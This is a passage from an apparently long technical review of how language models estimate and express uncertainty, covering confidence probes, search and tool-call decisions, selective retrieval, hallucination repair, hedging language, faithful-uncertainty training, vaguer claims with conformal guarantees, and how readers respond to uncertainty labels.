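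In most mismatches, the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed and the model did the opposite. Cheng and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. They also found that the hidden-state direction that predicts whether a tool is needed was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts whether the model will call one, at the last token and in the late layers where the model determines its next word. As with correctness probes, decoding this information from the hidden states does not show that the model uses it.

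The researchers then forced two models to follow the probe on new questions. A useful comparison is a rule that never calls a tool, which would make the wrong choice on exactly the questions that need one. The share of such questions can be calculated from the full datasets.

| Model and questions | Model's own decisions | Following the probe | Never calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% mismatched | 9.4% | about 14% |
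| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | about 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | about 28% |

The probe clearly contributed to the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B, but for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, taking the calculator away would have produced most of the improvement. However, this comparison counts only matched decisions, and a real system without the calculator would lose accuracy on the problems that needed it.

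The two studies use different score scales and different labels, so they may not disagree as much as they seem to about how well hidden states predict the need for a tool. Both define need by the model's own failures. When2Tool uses one attempt, so a question that a model gets right 90% of the time has a 10% chance of being labeled as needing a tool. Cheng and colleagues use ten attempts and count any failure, which raises that chance to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They therefore label many borderline questions as needing a tool.

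The type of task probably affects the strength of the signal more than the labelling method does. Each study used one labelling method throughout, and each found a weaker signal on ordinary factual questions. A sum with long numbers is recognizably hard, but a question about an architect's birth year looks much the same whether the architect is famous or obscure. The probes also had far fewer training examples from TruthfulQA than from the arithmetic set. For flagged facts such as dates and birthplaces, an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 is a more realistic guide than the headline range of 0.89 to 0.96.

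### When commercial products search

Outsiders can observe whether a commercial model searches, even though they can't probe its hidden states. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, audited five commercial products this way. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training had ended, and another 200 about widely known facts. Every question included an option to say there was too little information to answer. Each product could choose whether to use its own web search.

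| Product | Searched on general questions | Searched on news questions | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched mostly when they needed to. Mistral Small did not search on 152 news questions and chose the "not enough information" option on 90 of them, although a search would probably have found the answer. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

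Part of this apparent judgement is a response to time cues in the wording, such as the word "recent" or a year like 2025. These cues appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one general question. All three products searched less when a question lacked them, as one about an obscure architect's birth year would.

The audit also has serious measurement problems. The code counted every Gemini 2.5 Flash response as a search, so the results can't show when Gemini searches. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to search on 64% of the news questions but declined to answer most of those. Many of its explanations mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached the final answer. GPT-5 mini did not receive the instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

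The audit's questions also fall at two extremes, with few of the borderline cases where a confidence signal would matter most. Without search, every product answered at least 98.5% of the general questions correctly. All five products date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Unnecessary tool calls

In mathematics, models often call tools for problems they can already solve. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the school maths problems in GSM8K, first without tools and then with them. They called a problem simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. On these problems, the models still made an average of 0.93 tool calls. The average ranged from 0.09 for GLM-4.6 to 3.09 for ReTool-32B, a model trained specifically to use tools.

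Access to tools also lowered accuracy on the simple problems, by 6.8 points on average for leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points for models trained to use tools and 14.5 points for general open models. On harder problems, tools raised the leading models' accuracy by almost 30 points.

The calls probably do not explain all of the fall. GLM-4.6 lost 5.0 points while making 0.09 calls per problem, so more than half of its calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The tool instructions in the prompt may have been distracting. Selection may also have contributed, because if the researchers chose the simple problems from the same attempts that set the no-tool score, that score includes some good luck that would not repeat.

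Zeng and colleagues tested whether models save their tool calls for problems they can't solve alone. They had the models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, in a set that also included competition maths. The number of tool calls did not fall consistently as success rates rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved without tools, but often made none on problems it almost never solved.

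One cause of unnecessary tool calls is training that rewards only the final answer, because a model then gets the same reward whether it makes one call or five. During such training, the number of calls rose by as much as 65%. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded efficiency, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

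### Retrieving only when confidence is low

A system can use a confidence signal to decide which answers to check. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The model first answers from memory. A second prompt then asks whether the answer is correct, and the system computes

confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the first answer's confidence score is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents and the model answers again. The system then returns the answer with the higher score.

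The model answered 54.2% of the questions correctly from memory alone. Retrieving documents for every question raised accuracy by 17.77 points. Retrieving them only for the 25% of questions with the lowest confidence raised it by 9.09 points, just over half the full gain. Retrieving them for a random quarter of the questions would have raised it by about 4.4 points, so selecting questions by confidence roughly doubled the accuracy gain per search.

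The other half of the gain came from questions on which the model was more confident. Nearly 46% of the model's answers from memory were wrong, and the system searched on only 25% of questions, so it never checked the wrong answers to at least 21% of all questions.

The threshold also gave little control over how often the system searched. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.90 increased the share of questions searched only from 21.5% to 30.6%, because most confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, partly on judgements of its own answers. After that, the share could vary from 1.6% to 84%, and searching on 58% of questions gave 95% of the full gain. Fine-tuning only slightly improved the selection of questions to search. Searching on 19% of questions gained 8.3 points, compared with 7.9 points from 21.5% before.

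A system can also retrieve less without measuring confidence, by reading fewer passages or searching for a random half of the questions. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared a confidence-based policy with the best policy of this kind, allowing both the same average number of passages. The comparison covered seven combinations of model (Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B), question set and document source.

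With an average of half a passage per question, the confidence-based policy did better in all seven, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With an average of one passage or more, its advantage almost disappeared when each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. The advantage remained substantial only in some tests that searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where it reached 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

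The difference comes from how often passages spoil a right answer. The table compares answers from memory with answers after reading five passages:

| Model, questions and source | Right from memory | Right with passages | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, small pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
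| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Retrieval rarely does harm when the passages are good, and the confidence signal then matters mainly if the number of searches is limited. But when the passages are poor, searching for every question can be worse than not searching at all. Qwen3-32B scored 6.6 points lower on TriviaQA when it read five Wikipedia passages for every question. Searching only when the model's confidence is low therefore protects many correct answers.

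Dong and colleagues also measured how long the confidence check takes. The model has to answer from memory first, which takes nearly as long as answering with one retrieved passage, so the method saves time only if most questions then skip retrieval. A system that flags claims in a finished draft has already spent that time writing the draft.

### Poor and conflicting evidence

A search can fail even when every passage it returns is accurate, for instance because the passages are out of date. Huang describes another risk with questions that take several steps. To find the birth year of a building's architect, a system must first identify the architect. If it picks the wrong person, the later searches may return clear and consistent evidence about that person instead.

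Passages that agree may share a source. Three websites may give the same date, for example, because they all copied one biography. ASTUTE RAG, a method that Huang describes, labels each passage with its source and groups compatible accounts before the model answers. Keeping these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. The labels help a person see where a conflict comes from, but they do not reliably help the model choose the better source.

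Low confidence after a search can have several causes, and each calls for a different next step. Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, describes a controller that scores the evidence after every search and then picks an action:

- If a necessary fact is missing and another search is likely to help, it searches again.
- If the last search mostly repeated what the system already had, it rewrites the query first.
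- If passages conflict or look unreliable, it checks them, removes the weak ones and searches for replacements.
- If the evidence seems sufficient, the model answers.
- If more searching is unlikely to help, the model gives its best answer or abstains.

Pu compared this controller with a system that runs a fixed series of searches, using gpt-oss-120b on six question sets. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 0.572 with the controller and 0.555 with the fixed searches. The controller used 39% fewer tokens. Each set had only 100 questions, so the reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gain in F1.

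The controller decides whether the evidence is sufficient by predicting whether the model will answer correctly. As Pu notes, the model may answer correctly because it already knew the answer. The controller's decision to answer therefore does not show that the retrieved passages support the claim, and their support must be checked separately.

### What confidence means after retrieval

Once a model has read a passage, its confidence partly reflects what the passage contains. In an example from Julka (2026), *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, a system has to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search finds material about Ramesses II, whose temple stands nearby, and the model answers "Ramesses II" all five times. Because the answers agree, semantic entropy would be zero and would not flag the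 error.

The reason is that repeated answers vary only as much as the evidence and the random draw allow. In Julka's notation, simplified, the probability of an answer to a question is

p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, passages) × p(passages | question)

where the sum runs over all the sets of passages that the search might return. If it returns the same set every time, only one term remains, and taking more samples can't reveal that the passages are wrong.

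Julka found that all five sampled answers agreed for 59% of errors in a system that retrieved ordinary passages and 42% in one that retrieved facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities. These figures are upper limits on the share of errors that were repeated because of retrieval, since a model can also repeat an error it learned in training or give the same answer to an ambiguous question.

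A direct comparison of the answer with the passages can catch some of these errors. Julka used a small language model to judge whether each passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither, and combined the verdicts into a risk score:

risk = ½ × (1 − (supporting − contradicting) / total)

If two of five passages contradict an answer and the other three neither support nor contradict it, the risk is ½ × (1 + 0.4), or 0.7. In the Osireion case the passages contradicted the answer, so this score flagged the answer even though the repeated answers agreed. Across the tests, the score was almost uncorrelated with disagreement among answers (0.03), so each can catch errors the other misses.

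Requiring several checks to agree makes the accepted answers more reliable but greatly reduces their number. Julka's strictest rule accepted an answer only if the repeated answers agreed, the passages supported it and the knowledge graph linked it to the question. Only 7.7% of answers met this rule, and 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% when every answer was accepted.

Retrieval does not always make a confidence signal less reliable. In Xie and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the yes-or-no confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 without documents and 0.86 with them. Those documents were mostly helpful, whereas Julka's figures concern cases where the system went wrong. Returning the answer with the higher confidence is still risky, because a misleading passage can give a wrong answer higher confidence than the right answer it replaces.

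### Repairs that damage correct claims

A system can edit the wrong claim even when it has the right source. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested repairs on 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. The system split the answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B then judged whether the source supported each one, and the system repaired every claim whose probability of support was below 0.5.

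This judge ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but many of its flags were wrong. Among the claims that the researchers could match with human annotations, it flagged 2,584, of which people had marked only 1,035 as unsupported, a precision of 0.40. Its recall was 0.86. Only about 17% of the claims were unsupported, so even a modest rate of false alarms on supported claims produced more wrong flags than correct ones. The matching was approximate, which may account for some of the apparent errors.

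The researchers compared deleting a flagged claim, replacing it with a suitable passage from the source when one existed, and having Qwen-2.5-7B rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system fell back on a simpler repair. Qwen-2.5-32B had already judged the claims and also scored the repaired answers, so the researchers added two scorers from other model families, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B.

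| Repair | Claims kept | Fall in answers judged to contain unsupported content (Qwen / Llama / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62% | 39 / 26 / 4 points |
| Replace with source text | 72% | 32 / 22 / 3 points |
| Rewrite | 79% | 28 / 21 / 2 points |

All three scorers ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and the most text. Their estimates of how much unsupported content remained varied widely. After rewriting, Qwen still flagged unsupported content in 65% of the answers and Gemma in 98%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

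A good repair keeps the supported part of a mixed claim. One answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deleting the claim removed both facts, while rewriting it kept the one about prison. In a restaurant description, however, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a supported sentence on a different topic, which called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming".

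Human annotators had found no unsupported content in 176 of the 916 answers, but the system still edited 83.5% of these. Researchers evaluating a repair system should therefore report how many correct claims it changes as well as how many errors it removes.

How well the evidence supports an edited text is also a poor measure of whether the edit preserved the answer. Huang compares two editors that used the same evidence to revise draft answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset. EFEC, trained for the task, raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16% of cases. RARR, which prompts an existing model to make small changes, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90% of cases.

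## Stating a claim with an uncertainty label

If a search returns nothing about the architect, or the application has no search tool, the model can keep the flagged year and tell the reader that it is uncertain.

### Forms of label

| Form | Running example | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The architect was born in Lyon, possibly in 1912." | A rough sense of doubt about the year |
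| Number | "The architect was born in Lyon in 1912 (40% sure of the year)." | An exact degree of doubt, if the reader knows what the number measures |
| Marked span | The original sentence with "1912" highlighted | The location of the doubt |
| Reason for doubt | "The architect was born in Lyon, possibly in 1912, but I don't recall the exact year." | A hint about what to do next |
| Less specific claim | "The architect was born in Lyon in the 1910s." | A broader claim that is more likely to be true |

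Labels on single claims suit long answers because, as Yona and colleagues point out, a model can flag one date or one line of code without changing the rest of the text.

A model needs more than a confidence score to explain why it is unsure, because it can be unsure for different reasons. If two architects share a name, the model can say "It depends which of them you mean" so that the user can clarify the question. If the model doesn't remember a date, it can say "I don't recall the year" so that the user knows to look it up. Repeated answers might disagree equally in both cases, so the model can't choose the right explanation from the disagreement alone.

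A less specific claim contains no sign of doubt, so someone who reads "in the 1910s" can't tell that the model had a specific candidate year. Adding that year with an uncertainty label, as in "in the 1910s, possibly in 1912", gives the reader a date to check.

### Measuring faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues measure faithful uncertainty, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, with two quantities for each claim. Internal confidence is the share of fresh answers that do not contradict the claim:

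confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all sampled answers)

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the basis of the wording alone. In practice, researchers have a language model estimate it. The score for an answer is one minus the average gap between the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose ten fresh answers all name Lyon and four of them name 1912. The sentence "The architect was born in Lyon in 1912" has a decisiveness of about 1 for both claims, so the gaps are 0 and 0.6 and the score is 0.7. If readers take "possibly" to mean 50%, writing "possibly in 1912" reduces the second gap to 0.1 and raises the score to 0.95. Hedging the whole sentence, as in "Possibly, the architect was born in Lyon in 1912", gives gaps of 0.5 and 0.1, which brings the score back to 0.7.

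A model that is confident about nearly everything could score well without ever hedging. To prevent this, researchers group answers by internal confidence, average the scores within each group, and weight the groups equally. They call this measure conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). Perfect labels score 1, and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. According to Yona and colleagues, current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

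### Why faithful labels may be achievable

A model needs a confidence signal that matches facts about the world to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues argue that faithful labels require less, because the model only has to match its words to its own internal state, which can be computed from its weights. If it assigns 60% confidence to 1912 as the architect's birth year, it has to detect that confidence level and word the claim to match, whether or not the date is correct.

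Yona and colleagues also argue that labels preserve useful answers. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, abstaining on all of them avoids the 40% that are wrong but loses the 60% that are right. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the right answers. A model that labels its answers can keep all the right ones. They therefore propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treating a hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

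Yona and colleagues define confidence in a way that requires repeated sampling, which a model writing a single answer hasn't done. The SpanUQ probe provides some evidence that the model doesn't need to, since it uses the hidden states of one response to predict how much samples would disagree. But the model may not use that information when it chooses its words. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. The shortcut would look like faithful uncertainty in a test where the model usually has low confidence on questions with rare names.

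A perfectly faithful model still misleads some readers. If the architect was born in 1921 but the model answers 1912 ten times out of ten, the faithful sentence is "born in 1912", with no hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. An honest mistake harms a reader who relies on the date as much as any other confident error would.

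The right label also depends on which internal signal is used. Suppose a model names 1912 in four out of ten sampled answers but gives that year a confidence of nine out of ten when asked. The agreement among its answers supports "possibly", while its stated confidence supports "almost certainly". "Possibly" is the faithful label under Yona and colleagues' definition, which measures confidence by agreement.

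*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four confidence signals in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten answers, then hedges, and finally percentages that the models stated. In a smaller test without answer options, on models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, hedges had a lower calibration error than token probability (0.49 versus 0.54), but both errors were too high for either signal to be much use.

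Asking a model for an uncertainty label can also make token probability a less reliable basis for that label. In the multiple-choice test, the calibration error of token probability averaged 0.11 when the models only had to answer and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and gave examples. A system that bases its labels on token probability may therefore work better if it measures that probability before asking for a hedge.

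### What numbers people attach to hedges

Calculating decisiveness requires turning words into probabilities, and people disagree about how to do that. For each of seven languages, Terranova and colleagues showed 80 hedged answers to between seven and ten native speakers, who gave the lowest and highest confidence that the AI model seemed to have in each answer. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, so even one person interprets a hedge as a wide range of probabilities.

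Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher values than speakers of the other languages, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest hedges lower values. Some of these differences may come from the sentences rather than the languages, because GPT-5 mini wrote the sentences separately in each language and native speakers did not check all of them before the study.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They collected five scores for each of 10,000 sentences and kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 scores that were close to the average reliable raters had given at the same confidence level. This filter removed careless answers, but probably also sincere disagreement. A table or program based on the remaining scores will make hedges look more precise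 than they are.

### Whether models use hedges consistently

If a model always used "perhaps" at the same level of confidence, a reader or a program could learn what the word means for that model, even if people use it differently. In May 2026, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan) tested for this consistency on 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B.

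For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it, using agreement across samples as the measure. They then checked how far this average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. They also ranked the hedges by average confidence and compared the rankings between datasets. Sentences with no hedge counted as a category of their own. These are the five models for which they highlight results with and without that category:

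| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Rank correlation between datasets | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A hedge's meaning was fairly stable within one dataset but shifted between datasets. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within datasets and 0.26 between them. The rankings looked consistent mainly because unhedged sentences differed from hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell sharply for every model in the table except Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, a hedge therefore shows that the model is less sure than usual but gives little idea of how much less.

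Within a dataset, the hedges also had similar average confidence levels, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Liu and Cohan argue that too little variation in the models' confidence doesn't explain this, since confidence usually ran from 0 to 1 within a task. But a range depends only on the two most extreme values. If a model was confident in most of its answers, its hedges would cluster at high confidence even if it chose them well. The clustering is therefore weaker evidence of poor word choice than the shifts between datasets.

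Explicit instructions to hedge help some models. Tao and colleagues converted models' wording into confidence scores and measured how well those scores separated right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if unsure raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but the same instruction raised GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. The scoring treats a refusal as zero confidence, so part of Claude's gain may come from declining questions rather than from better hedges.

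### Labels in long answers

Many answers mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, each for a paragraph about a person, company, film, disease or astronomical object. Each request lists the facts to include, such as a birthplace and a date of birth. Each fact also has a short question and reference answer, so the researchers could compare long and short answers.

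They tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama-3-70B. They asked each model every short question five times and counted a fact as known if at least one answer was right. They then told each model to write the paragraphs and express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of.

In the paragraphs, the models expressed uncertainty about only 0.8% to 6.0% of the facts they didn't know. For the short questions, the range was 0.5% to 5.4%. When models expressed uncertainty in a paragraph, it was often about something they knew. Only 8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uncertain statements were about facts it didn't know, compared with 58% of Qwen2-7B's. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

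These figures do not measure faithful uncertainty, because UNCLE defines knowledge by correct answers. Suppose the architect was born in 1912 and a model gives that year in 40% of its attempts. The model has a 92% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, so UNCLE would probably count the year as known and treat "possibly in 1912" as a misplaced hedge, although the hedge is right by the agreement measure. Under UNCLE, the model should also hedge a wrong year that it repeats every time, whereas a faithful model would state that year flatly. Repeated errors probably can't explain the whole result, though, since they would have to make up at least 94% of the unknown facts.

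A model that learns to label uncertain claims when answering short questions may not do so when writing paragraphs. After training on short questions alone, Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty about 13% of unknown facts in paragraphs. Training on long answers raised this to 41%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model on its own answers with suitable hedges added. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds the training data in five steps:

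1. Sample an answer to a question from the model.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim as the share of its other sampled answers that do not contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
5. Combine the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers did this for ten sampled answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They skipped the second step because nearly all the answers contained a single claim. They then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers so that it could write a suitable hedge without repeated sampling.

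The method needs no reference answers, because it does not try to make the model more accurate. It trains on the model's answers, both rare and common, in proportion to how often the model gives them. This should leave the underlying distribution of answers unchanged.

In one version, a second model worked the hedge into the sentence. In the other, the researchers added a fixed phrase at the end, such as "It is very likely." The table gives cMFG scores on new PopQA questions:

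| | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training with hedges inside the sentence worked best for all three models. OLMo2 13B also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, although it was trained only on PopQA data. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions, and 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA.

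The weakest hedges can mislead readers. If ten sampled answers give ten different years, each year contradicts the other nine, so its confidence is zero and the method labels it "impossible", even though one of the ten may be right. On PopQA, the trained OLMo2 13B attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54% of its answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. A reader would take this as evidence against Michell, when the model had no good grounds for naming anyone. Abstaining, or writing "I don't know, and this name is only a guess", would describe that state better.

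### Why not hedge everything?

If a model labels every claim as uncertain, as in "possibly born in Lyon, possibly in 1912," the reader can't tell which claim to check. This is true even if the labels are calibrated, as they would be for a model that gives 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A cautious developer might still choose such labels so that the model never sounds more confident than it should.

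Uniform hedging also hides what the model knows. Yang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B ten questions, each with a confident and an uncertain answer, to teach it when to hedge. On short questions, it then expressed uncertainty about 92% of the facts it didn't know, but it correctly stated only 14% of the facts it did know, down from 89%.

The cMFG score does not penalise uniform hedging enough. If a model always used a hedge that readers take to mean 50%, the gap between its stated and actual confidence would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25 across the confidence groups. The model would score 0.75, about the same as the best results of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Yona and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues both describe 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence, which is true of a model that never hedges but not of this one.

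The trained models vary their hedges. OLMo2 13B called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. But the score alone can't show how well they match each hedge to the claim. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts its confidence as a number, and it had the highest score on PopQA, 0.81. About 98% of its predictions lay between 10% and 70%, and none exceeded 80%, so part of its gain may have come from avoiding high values. A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be a useful second measure, because a model that always used the same hedge would gain nothing from it.

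### Making the claim less specific

A model can also make a claim less specific until it is confident in it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls this selective abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and states its confidence in those too. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

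Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40% to "in 1912", 75% to "in the 1910s" and 95% to "in the early twentieth century". A 70% threshold produces "in the 1910s", and a 90% threshold produces "in the early twentieth century".

To measure what the text loses, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

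Wikidata, a public database of facts, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps more than two-thirds of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

Goren and colleagues tested selective abstraction on biographies and other long factual answers by GPT-5.2, two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models. They compared it with deleting low-confidence claims, averaging the error rate over different amounts of retained information. Selective abstraction had a lower average error for every model, by 21% on biographies and 13% on the other answers. It was only 7% to 8% better than letting the models rewrite uncertain claims freely. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting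 them, and not from the graded series of versions.

The method depends on the confidence score, because it leaves a false claim unchanged if the score is high. Goren and colleagues used stated confidence, which worked better in their tests than token probability or P(True). Several other studies found different results on short questions, so a developer should compare the signals on the intended task.

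### How vagueness can carry a guarantee

With enough questions whose answers are known, researchers can choose how vague a model must be to keep its error rate below a target. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, do this as follows:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group them by meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and keep adding the answers closest to it. This might give {1912}, then {1911, 1912}, then all the sampled years in the 1910s.
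3. Have a language model write a claim that covers each set, such as "in 1911 or 1912" or "in the 1910s".
4. Choose a coverage level λ, and use the narrowest claim whose set contains at least that share of the samples.
5. Test different values of λ on calibration questions. For each value, start from the assumption that the error rate is above the target, and accept the value only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption.

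If 40 of the 100 answers say 1912 and another 35 name other years in the 1910s, a λ of 70% gives "in the 1910s". The guarantee has the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing a setting with an error rate of 20% or less on new questions.

In one example, Llama-3-8B was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. "Kiev" was wrong, and so was a broader answer, a city in central or eastern Ukraine. The broadest answer, a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, was correct. By broadening its answers like this, the model made fewer false claims on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was giving exact answers.

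The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new questions are independent draws from the same source, so a λ chosen on famous architects may fail on obscure ones. It also assumes that the calibration labels are right, and here a language model produced them by judging whether each vague claim fitted the reference answer. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it does not mean that any particular claim, such as the architect's decade of birth, has an 80% chance of being true.

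Some target error rates may be impossible to reach. If all 100 answers give the same wrong year, the first set already covers every sample and no value of λ makes the claim vaguer. The error rate can't fall below the share of questions where this happens.

Goren and colleagues choose their threshold in a similar way. For each calibration claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is true, then pick one threshold that meets or exceeds this value for the required share of claims. Over repeated tests, the error rate averaged close to the target but varied somewhat because the calibration sets were small.

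A system can easily satisfy a guarantee about errors by making claims that say almost nothing, such as "The architect was born at some point." *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes a similar control for AI agents, warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting both how much specificity a system retains and how often its claims are supported.

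## How readers respond to uncertainty labels

An uncertainty label on the architect's birth year is useful only if it improves what the reader does next. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance, as when a reader copies "1912" into an article though the year was 1921. They call rejecting a right answer underreliance, as when a reader discards a correct 1912 because of the word "possibly". A good label reduces overreliance without adding much underreliance, and it leads readers to check the year rather than the city.

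Experiments often use yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of the questions, and readers agree with a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones. Then

reader accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

If a label reduces readers' acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, their overall accuracy stays the same when the AI is right half the time and falls when the AI is usually right. Many experiments use an AI that is right half the time, so their overall accuracy figures are a poor guide to how labels would affect readers of more accurate systems.

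### Hedges in the first person

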